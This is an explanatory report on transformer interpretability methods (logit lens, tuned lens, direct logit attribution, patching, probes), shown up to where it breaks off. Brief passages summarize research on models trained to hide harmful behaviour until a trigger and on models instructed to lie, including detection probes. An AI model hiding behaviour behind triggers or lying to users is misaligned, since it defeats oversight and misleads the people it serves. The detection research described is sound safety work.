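# The Logit Lens, Patchscopes and Activation Steering: Reading and Changing a Transformer's Residual Stream

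## The residual stream and what it means to read or change it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and much of their work is figuring out what those numbers represent. Three standard tools for this work, the logit lens, patchscopes and activation steering, all operate on a running vector called the residual stream.

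### From text to a next-token distribution

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of d numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. A prompt of ten tokens becomes ten vectors, one for each token's position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

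h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where h_l is the vector that enters layer l and F_l(h_l) is what the layer adds. This is shorthand, since F_l has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and it is the only part that moves anything between positions. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that transforms the vector at each position on its own. Because of attention, the vector at the last word of "The capital of France is" can carry information about France, although the word at that position is only "is".

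Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the vector at a position after L layers is the sum of the original embedding, h_0, and everything those layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this sum central to interpretability. The paper describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only by "writing" to the stream (adding to it) and "reading" from it (taking it as input). What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) remove information by writing the negative of what they read. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is an activation.

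After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called the final normalization, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token, so about 50,000 rows in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM, to take two of the models that Belrose and colleagues studied. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its raw score:

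logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

P(token i) = exp(logit_i) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of token y after context x as proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the vector the model has computed for the context and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the token's logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7.

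Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so it can at best predict the next token from the current one alone, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Any better prediction has to come from what the layers add.

The usual measure of how much two next-token distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as tokens that are likely under P become less likely under Q.

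### How one vector holds many facts

In a middle layer, the activation at a single position may have to hold the identity of the current token, its grammatical role, the language of the text, the person the sentence is about and some early evidence about the next word. The stream reserves no particular coordinates for any of these. Elhage and colleagues point out that, setting normalization aside, rotating the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect any single number in the activation to mean anything by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with the inside of an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and individual neurons do have a special status.

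If single numbers are the wrong unit, directions are the obvious candidate. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it as a sum, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation is all of those vectors added together. Barez and colleagues attach a strength to each concept:

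h ≈ α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + α_3 φ_3 + …

Here φ_i is the direction for concept i, and α_i measures how strongly the concept is present. We can estimate α_i by taking the dot product of h with φ_i, and strengthen the concept by adding more of φ_i to h. Much of this report relies on these two operations.

The dot product recovers α_i exactly only if φ_i has length one and is perpendicular to all the other directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model seems to need more than that, even though d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The space has room for many more directions that are *nearly* perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of a right angle, so a reading along one picks up very little of the other, and the errors stay small as long as few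 concepts are present at once. The idea that models use this to represent more concepts than they have dimensions is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts a layer can hold can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if concepts have to be both stored and retrieved linearly. Whether large trained models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues note.

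The strong form of the linear hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since its defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want every such claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset.

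A case they recount shows why this demand is needed. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which one could easily have taken as proof that the model stored the board nonlinearly. When the classifiers instead had to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did store the board as directions, but the researchers had first looked for the wrong concept, the color of each piece rather than whose it was.

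According to Lee and colleagues, the proofs that next-token training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding, but experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Nobody has yet explained this gap between theory and experiment.

### Why two layers need not use the same directions

If a model has a direction for "this text is in French" at layer 10, it may use the same direction at layer 30, since layer 10's output stays in the sum. But the direction can change, because every layer reads and writes through its own learned matrices. Layer 20 could read the concept along one direction, cancel it there and write it back along another, and later layers could learn to read it from the new direction. The training loss depends only on the final distribution, so the vector has to fit W_U only after the last layer.

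Such changes from layer to layer are called representational drift, and there is good evidence that they happen. Belrose and colleagues measured which dimensions of the activations tend to vary together at every layer of the open model Pythia 12B, and compared the patterns. After they removed two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison, the patterns grew steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists drift across layers as one way real directions fall short of the ideal.

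Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge true and false statements, instructing it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for each instruction. This gave one "truth direction" for honest runs and another for lying runs. The two directions are roughly parallel where true and false statements first separate, become perpendicular further up, and point almost opposite ways in the late layers. The comparison is between the two instructions at the same layer, so it does not measure how far either direction turns between layers. But since the angle between them changes, at least one must turn.

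### Reading, intervening, and what each can establish

Reading an activation means computing something from it without changing the model's run. Intervening means replacing the activation, or adding to it, while the model is running, then letting the remaining layers compute from the changed value. Reading can show that information is decodable, meaning that some method can extract it from an activation, while intervening can show that the information is used, meaning that the model's later computation depends on it. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between the formation of a representation and its use, and fairly criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

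The standard tool for reading is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as sentiment, from activations with known labels. A linear probe computes W h + b and converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy on fresh examples is evidence that the property is decodable, though a powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also training the same probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy. Even a large difference doesn't show that the model uses the property, which may be left over from earlier processing and play no role in later layers.

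This does not matter for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, which only requires that the information be decodable. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built for models trained to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction came from contrasts as simple as "yes" versus "no" in answer to whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it ranked a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

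To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene, and the standard method is activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the corresponding place in the other, and measure how the output changes. Yang and colleagues patched individual attention heads, replacing a head's output in honest runs with its average output from lying runs. Most heads made little or no difference. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads together produced most of the shift towards the false answer, while patching an equal number of randomly chosen heads produced almost none. The same middle-layer patches also turned the truth direction. Because they changed the answer and the direction at once, they don't show that the turning causes the lie, and Yang and colleagues claim only that the two have a common cause.

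An experimenter can also erase instead of copying. In amnesic probing, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along a probe's direction w and checks whether the model does worse. A drop in performance is evidence that the model uses the erased information, provided that the erasure removed nothing else. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since the model may also hold it in a second place.

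Probes also have practical drawbacks. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in *Lenses* that someone has to choose the labels beforehand and train a separate probe for every layer, and that the answers may have little to do with the task the model was built for. The logit lens needs no labels or trained probes because it uses the model's own output matrix.

### A model small enough to work by hand

To show every number, the later sections use a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream, no normalization and a vocabulary of three tokens. At a middle layer the activation is (0.5, 1.0). The later layers add (1.5, 0), so the final activation is (2.0, 1.0). The model computes its output from the dot products of this activation with the rows of W_U.

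| Token | Row of W_U | Logit at (2.0, 1.0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 4 | 88.0% |
| Rome | (0, 2) | 2 | 11.9% |
| blue | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.1% |

If we set the second number of the middle activation to zero, the final activation becomes (2.0, 0), the logits become 4, 0 and −2, and the probability of Paris rises to 98%. The second number was "used" in the sense that the output depended on it; it had been raising Rome's probability. The toy model is unrealistic in that its later layers add the same (1.5, 0) whatever their input, whereas a real layer's contribution depends on its input.

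The logit lens multiplies the middle activation (0.5, 1.0) by W_U, skipping the later layers. A patchscope copies the activation into a run on a different prompt, and the model continues the text from there. Activation steering adds another vector to the activation before the later layers run.

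## The logit lens: decoding middle layers with the model's own output matrix

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier. We take the activation h_l at some layer l, put it through the model's final normalization, multiply by W_U and apply the softmax:

P_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, computed separately at each layer and position in the text. Researchers usually display these probabilities as a grid of layers against positions, where each cell shows the most probable token and one number, such as its probability.

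At the last layer, the formula is the model's own output computation, so the lens must reproduce the model's actual prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt forbids, checks this for every prompt, which is a quick way to catch mistakes such as normalizing twice. Words made of several tokens have no single row in W_U, so the paper follows only their first token.

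### What the lens leaves out

Belrose and colleagues write the model's final logits as a function of the activation at layer l:

logits = W_U · norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + …)

If we set all the F terms to zero, we get the logit lens. So the lens computes what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

In the toy model, the middle activation is (0.5, 1.0) and the later layers add (1.5, 0).

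| Token | Logit lens at (0.5, 1.0) | Lens probability | Added by later layers | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 26% | +3 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 72% | 0 | 2 |
| blue | −1.5 | 2% | −1.5 | −3 |

The lens gives Rome 72%, though the model ends on Paris with 88%. The reading correctly describes the activation, whose dot product with Rome's row is larger than its dot product with Paris's. But the toy's later layers always add the same vector, so this activation always leads to Paris, and the reading doesn't mean that the model was going to answer Rome and then switched.

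*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that the same thing can happen in real models, where later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10. It adds that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. For example, an activation can encode that a word is the subject of its sentence without making any particular next token more likely.

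So failing to find something with the lens is only weak evidence that it is absent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used the lens to compare cases where a model's answer depended on its written reasoning (faithful reasoning) with cases where it did not. At the second-to-last layer, the answer token's logit differed by only 0.017 on average between the two, and the layer-by-layer curves looked the same. The paper concludes that reading one token at a time cannot separate the two kinds of case, and uses trained probes instead.

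A positive reading shows that the information is decodable, not that the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues call the lens correlational rather than causal.

### The first experiments, on GPT-2

*interpreting GPT*, a LessWrong post by nostalgebraist (2020), gave the method its name. The post mainly studies the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so multiplying the first vector by this matrix gives back roughly the input token, and multiplying the last one gives the prediction for the next token. It was unclear whether the vectors in between would decode to anything sensible.

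On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" in the middle layers before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", and the model's final prediction was a comma, but the text continued with "billion". The lens readings approach the model's output whether or not that output is right.

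The top token shows only part of a layer's distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked how each earlier layer ranked the token that the model finally preferred. In most cases the middle layers had already narrowed the candidates drastically, even if the top ones were not yet in their final order. A third measurement, the KL divergence between the final distribution and each layer's distribution, dropped abruptly between the embedding and the first layer, then fell smoothly.

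nostalgebraist read this drop as a sign that GPT-2 discards the input token at once. That was surprising. One would expect early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual handover in the middle.

Two commenters on the post suggested measuring from the input as well, and one of them pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. It is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so a layer can be close to the final output without being far from the input. The input distribution puts almost all its probability on one token t, so the new measurement reduces to about log(1/P_l(t)), which measures how improbable layer l makes the input token. There was still a quick jump after the embedding, but it was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, whereas a random token would rank around 25,000th on average. In an addendum,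 nostalgebraist called the earlier picture misleading.

The correction also helped with a puzzle in the original post. One test text explained that people sometimes use "plasma" for a state of matter, and then continued, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached a high rank only in the very last layers. If the model had thrown the input away, it was unclear where it had copied the word from. The addendum showed that, at the position where "plasma" first occurred, the input token kept a strikingly high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but did not test this with an intervention. The post also contains evidence against the guess, since the tokens "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 passage.

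Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had published a very similar method a few months earlier. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* applied BERT's output layer to each of its earlier layers. BERT is trained to restore masked words, so its output at a position is the word that belongs there, not the next one. On unmasked sentences, the intermediate layers of most BERT-type models decoded to the input tokens with over 80% accuracy. In GPT-2 the input and the target are different tokens, so a single vector has to retain information about the input token while the layers build up a prediction of the next one.

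### Why the output matrix can read a middle layer at all

The logit lens could fail on a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2. As nostalgebraist notes, each layer could first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way. This would lose no information, but multiplying the middle activations by the output matrix would no longer give sensible token predictions.

The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. The first is the residual connection. Every layer computes x + f(x), so leaving the vector alone is easy, and the same directions tend to persist unless changing them is useful. The second is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Making a change in one layer with a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1, while spreading it over ten layers with a weight of 0.1 each adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors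 many small changes over one big one, which would explain why the guesses improve gradually.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kao and colleagues found that the early layers of BERT-large decoded much worse than those of BERT-base, although both models have residual connections and layer normalization. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues found that model families with similar architectures become decodable at markedly different depths, and they suspect differences in training. For some models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens gives poor readings through much of the network.

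### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes the running total in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution decodes one of the terms in that total, such as the output of a single layer, MLP or attention head. The final activation is the sum

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where a_l is what the attention part of layer l adds and m_l is what its MLP adds. The final normalization divides this sum by a number that depends on all of it. If we hold that number fixed at its value in the actual run, everything that remains is linear, and the contributions of the separate terms add up to the final logits.

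The fourth column of the toy table is a direct logit attribution. The later layers add 3 to Paris's logit and nothing to Rome's. Paris is 1 behind Rome at the middle activation, so it ends 2 ahead. Researchers generally compare logits by their difference, because only the differences affect the output probabilities.

According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens identifies where an answer becomes visible, while direct logit attribution can identify which components write it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further divides each head's contribution by the earlier position the head took it from, to measure how much each part of the prompt adds to a token's logit. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) breaks MLP outputs down into the contributions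 of single parameter vectors, and finds that many of these contributions promote a recognizable group of tokens. It then uses the decomposition to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%.

The method counts only what a component sends directly to the output, although later layers also read what the component wrote and compute with it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the resulting errors. The normalization changes the size of the scores from one prediction to the next, which is fairly harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of heads at any one prediction. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and cancellation can even give the score the wrong sign. The worst error occurs when a head writes something that only a later MLP turns into evidence for the answer, because projecting the head's output onto the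 vocabulary then shows nothing.

A component that works mainly through later layers still gets a direct score, which often looks plausible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives the example of an MLP whose output matters because a head in the next layer uses it. To see what the MLP contributes, we have to multiply its output first by that head's matrix and then by W_U. If we skip the first step, we are reading a side effect, and the paper calls the resulting interpretations illusory. According to the paper, many studies have justified such readings only by how sensible they look.

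*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrated the problem with constructed examples. It examined a head in the first layer of a four-layer model and picked out tokens, including "bottom" and "Church", whose unembedding rows happen to align with what that head writes. It then constructed prompts on which the model predicts those tokens, such as one about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the". The head got a high score for "bottom", but its score stayed the same when it received input from unrelated texts, so the score can't reflect information from the prompt. Later parts of this model erase what the head wrote, but direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing as separate contributions.

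One way to check an attribution score is to remove the component and see what happens. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) did this for errors in which a model writes a plus for a minus or the reverse. In Llama and Qwen, the highest-scoring attention head contributed between one-seventh and half as much to the wrong sign's lead as the highest-scoring MLP layer. Ablation, here setting a component's output to zero, supported these scores. In one comparison, the best single head had under 7% of the combined effect of the MLP layers, and removing it corrected no answers. In Qwen, zeroing all the attention in layer 77 also fixed none of the errors. In Phi, the attribution scores favored a head over the MLP layers, but after ablation the paper still concludes that no single head carries the wrong sign.

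### Where in the network an answer forms

Much recent work with the lens tries to find the layer at which a model settles on its answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Each question had four options, and the lens ranked the letters A to D at every layer. They define the "hard decision layer" as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves the most. These are the accuracies of the lens's top-ranked letter on CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday reasoning questions:

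| Model | Hard decision layer | Before it | After it | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Every model has a hard decision layer by definition, so the interesting results are the size of the jump and its consistent location. The jump stays at the same layer across datasets, except that it shifts for Llama and Granite on the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA. It accounts for nearly all of Qwen's gain, but Llama's later layers add another 17 points.

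It is also unclear what the models compute at that layer. They may determine the content of the answer earlier, in a form that the lens can't read, and only convert it to a letter at the jump. A result from another dataset suggests this. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy rose only to 57% at the jump and reached 77% at the end, while with letters it rose to 70% and then 72%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also note that middle layers might favor forms such as "b" or "second", which they left out of their ranking. Patching activations between questions just before the jump could help settle this, but the study includes no intervention.

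Curth and colleagues asked whether models need more layers for harder problems. They gave models short family stories, such as one where John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and had them complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories chained 2 to 10 relations, with 100 stories per length, and the answer was always one of 14 family words. In every model they tested, from GPT-2 up to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the lens started giving family words very high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, accuracy started rising a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

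They also ran a patching experiment. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then restored the original activation at a single layer and position and measured how far the original answer came back. In longer stories, restoring the activation at the changed word generally stopped working at an earlier layer, which means the information had already moved to other positions. This supports the broader claim that models spread their computation over more layers for longer chains. But it doesn't confirm the lens reading, because patching tracks when information moves between words, while the lens tracks when the answer becomes readable at the last word.

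In Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the models Curth and colleagues tested, up to 50% of the answers the lens decoded from the middle layers were correct for the longest stories, but the model's final accuracy was 10%. They attribute this partly to an unfamiliar prompt format. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar explains why models are bad at counting letters. Asked how often a letter occurs in a word, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Yet linear probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers.

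To find out where the models lose the correct count, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrong answers and, at each layer, subtracted the lens probability of the correct answer from that of the model's answer. The difference rose sharply in the final layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute a loss of about 9% of probability mass to the final layer's attention heads, 8% to its MLP and 4% to the MLP one layer earlier. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP.

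Part of this pattern follows from the study's design. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the model's answer is always more probable than the correct one at the last layer, which makes the gap positive there. If early layers give both numbers little probability, the gap has to grow at some later layer, whether or not any layer suppresses the correct count. The probes were also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information may never have reached that position.

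Activation patching gave only partial support. Restoring one Qwen head's activation from a correct run consistently made results worse, by around 10–15% on the experimenters' scale. They place this head in the final layer but label it layer 32, and Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so it may not be one of the components identified with the lens.

The evidence is better for a related failure. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, a classification task with misleadingly labelled examples in the prompt. At layers 9 to 11, the lens decoded the correct answer about 100% of the time, both with these examples and in a control condition. By layer 14, its accuracy had fallen to 0% with the misleading labels and 49% in the control. Because the same lens was used in both conditions, a general bias in the lens can't easily explain the difference. Patching activations at five layers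 recovered 89.2% of the gap between the conditions, so those layers carry the effect. The five include layers 9 and 10, where the lens readings were the same in both conditions. The activations must already have differed there in a way that affected later layers but did not show in the lens readings.

The clearest confirmation comes from much smaller models. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly. One model learned to start from an entity in an artificial knowledge graph and follow a list of relations from one entity to the next. Its training covered chains of up to 11 steps and rewarded only the final answer. On chains of 14 steps, the lens still showed each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, with a peak probability of 0.95–1.00 for the first 11 steps and about 0.90–0.92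 for the next two.

If the activation at position 5 holds the fifth entity, replacing it should change the rest of the chain. Liang and colleagues swapped in the activation from a run that started from a different entity but followed the same relations. In 90.6% of 64 cases, the lens then showed, at the next position, exactly the entity that the other run would have reached. In 73.4%, the model's final answer also matched the other run's chain. Swapping at position 12, beyond the training length, redirected the next step in 56% of cases. These models have three layers and learned only this task. The same layers also process the vector on every pass, which creates an unusually strong training pressure to keep it in one format that ordinary language models lack.

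## Why the logit lens misreads some models, and how the tuned lens corrects it

The logit lens assumes that the output matrix can decode middle-layer activations, an assumption that Barez and colleagues consider its critical limitation. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption fails badly for several open models and proposed a correction, the tuned lens, which researchers still use.

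### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, and tried applying the last layer before decoding. This version decodes h_l + F_L(h_l) instead of h_l, where F_L(h_l) is what the last layer adds to h_l. It helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues used it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the abstract of the original transformer paper as input, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

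The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token is often the input token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the lens would return "is". This may be an accurate reading, since the activation still contains the input token, but it gives no information about the next token. A layer-by-layer comparison of BLOOM with GPT-2 would therefore compare two different kinds of information.

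Even sensible-looking readings can be biased. Suppose a model's final layer gives "the" a probability of 4%, averaged over a large sample of text. An unbiased lens would also give it 4% on average at every layer, even if the two disagree at particular positions. Belrose and colleagues averaged the distributions for GPT-Neo-2.7B and found that the KL divergence between the final layer's average and the logit lens's average was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The logit lens therefore gives the tokens the model favors about 16 to 32 times too little probability, taking a geometric average. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a percent.

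Bias makes it harder to interpret the lens's outputs as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that an observer should not be able to predict which way a rational reasoner's beliefs will move. If the lens always gives some token too little probability in middle layers, that token's probability will tend to rise later whatever the text, so the rise reveals little about how the model processed this particular prompt.

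### Where the errors come from

One cause is that later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average. The logit lens replaces this contribution with zero, which can leave the activation outside the output matrix's normal input range. In the toy model, leaving out the later layers' (1.5, 0) made the lens favor Rome. If we learn this constant and add it before decoding, the vector becomes (2.0, 1.0) and the lens gives Paris a probability of 88%, as the model does. In a real model the contribution varies with the input, so a constant can supply only its average.

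Representational drift is a second cause. Suppose the toy model's middle layer rotated its activation by 90 degrees and a later layer rotated it back. The first rotation turns (0.5, 1.0) into (−1.0, 0.5), which holds the same information in a form W_U is not adapted to.

| Vector that W_U decodes | Logits for Paris, Rome, blue | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, 1.0) | 1, 2, −1.5 | 26%, 72%, 2% |
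| Rotated (−1.0, 0.5) | −2, 1, 0.5 | 3%, 60%, 37% |
| Rotated back (0.5, 1.0) | 1, 2, −1.5 | 26%, 72%, 2% |
| Rotated back, plus (1.5, 0) | 4, 2, −3 | 88%, 12%, 0.1% |

The probability of "blue" jumps from 2% to 37%, although the activation contains no new evidence for that word. Belrose and colleagues found that the gradual drift between layers is often followed by a sharp change at the final layer, whose output is in the format W_U is meant to decode.

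The third cause is a small number of dimensions with extremely high variance, called rogue or outlier dimensions. They are unevenly spread over the layers; the two in Pythia 12B, for example, first appear at layer 4. A lens that depends on such a dimension can go wrong at layers where it is missing, or where it is present but the output matrix is not suited to it. Normalization may be one way these dimensions cause errors. If 999 of an activation's 1,000 numbers have size 1 and the other has size 100, their root mean square is about 3.3. Dividing by that to normalize the activation shrinks the 999 ordinary numbers to less than a third of their size.

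### A trained map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for these problems by applying an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant, before the usual decoding:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l can undo a rotation or shrink an outlier dimension, and the vector b_l can supply the average of what later layers add. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, a pair that Belrose and colleagues call a translator. In the rotated toy example, A_l is the reverse rotation and b_l is (1.5, 0). Applying both gives the last row of the table.

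To train the translators, they run ordinary text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjust A_l and b_l to minimize the average KL divergence

E[ D_KL(P_final ‖ P_lens,l) ]

where P_final is the model's output distribution and P_lens,l is the tuned lens's distribution at layer l. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, which is simply the logit lens. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

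Because the tuned lens reuses the model's own W_U, it is much smaller than a lens with a new output matrix for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has about 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), while a new output matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that these new matrices took longer to train and often made worse predictions.

The loss also uses the model's output as its target, so training does not reward the lens for being more accurate than the model. Probes trained on correct answers lack this safeguard. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a small neural network to correct Gemma-2-2B's activations so that they decode to the right answer. On geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", it reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, though the model answered only 60% correctly. The network may have learned some of these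 answers from its training labels rather than from the model.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, mainly by measuring its perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log P(t), where t is the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families they tested, and far less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Its results also varied less between separately trained models. The tuned lens produced readable predictions on the passage where the logit lens had failed before layer 21 of GPT-Neo.

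It has since become a standard tool. For instance, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies it to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models. The paper uses artificial sequences whose true next-token probabilities are known, and measures how far each layer's reading is from those probabilities.

### Using one layer's lens on another layer, or another model

If drift is gradual, a translator trained for one layer should also work on its neighbors. Belrose and colleagues tried every translator for Pythia 12B on every other layer and recorded how much its prediction loss increased. The increase was usually modest for nearby layers and larger for layers whose patterns of variation were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the increase in loss. This supports drift as an explanation for the logit lens's errors. Loss also increased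 more when translators trained on layers with outlier dimensions were used on layers without them than in the reverse case.

Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix and compared the result with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the two lenses did not differ significantly. So in this case fine-tuning barely changed the format that the lens reads.

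### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A trained map could reach low perplexity by relying on features that merely correlate with the model's output. To test this, Belrose and colleagues developed a method called causal basis extraction. It searches for the direction v that most affects the lens when erased, where erasing means replacing the activation's component along v with its average over a dataset. They measure the effect by the influence

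σ(v) = E[ D_KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased) ) ]

where f is the lens. The search then looks for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. They use the average because setting a component to zero could push the activation outside its normal range and do damage that has nothing to do with lost information.

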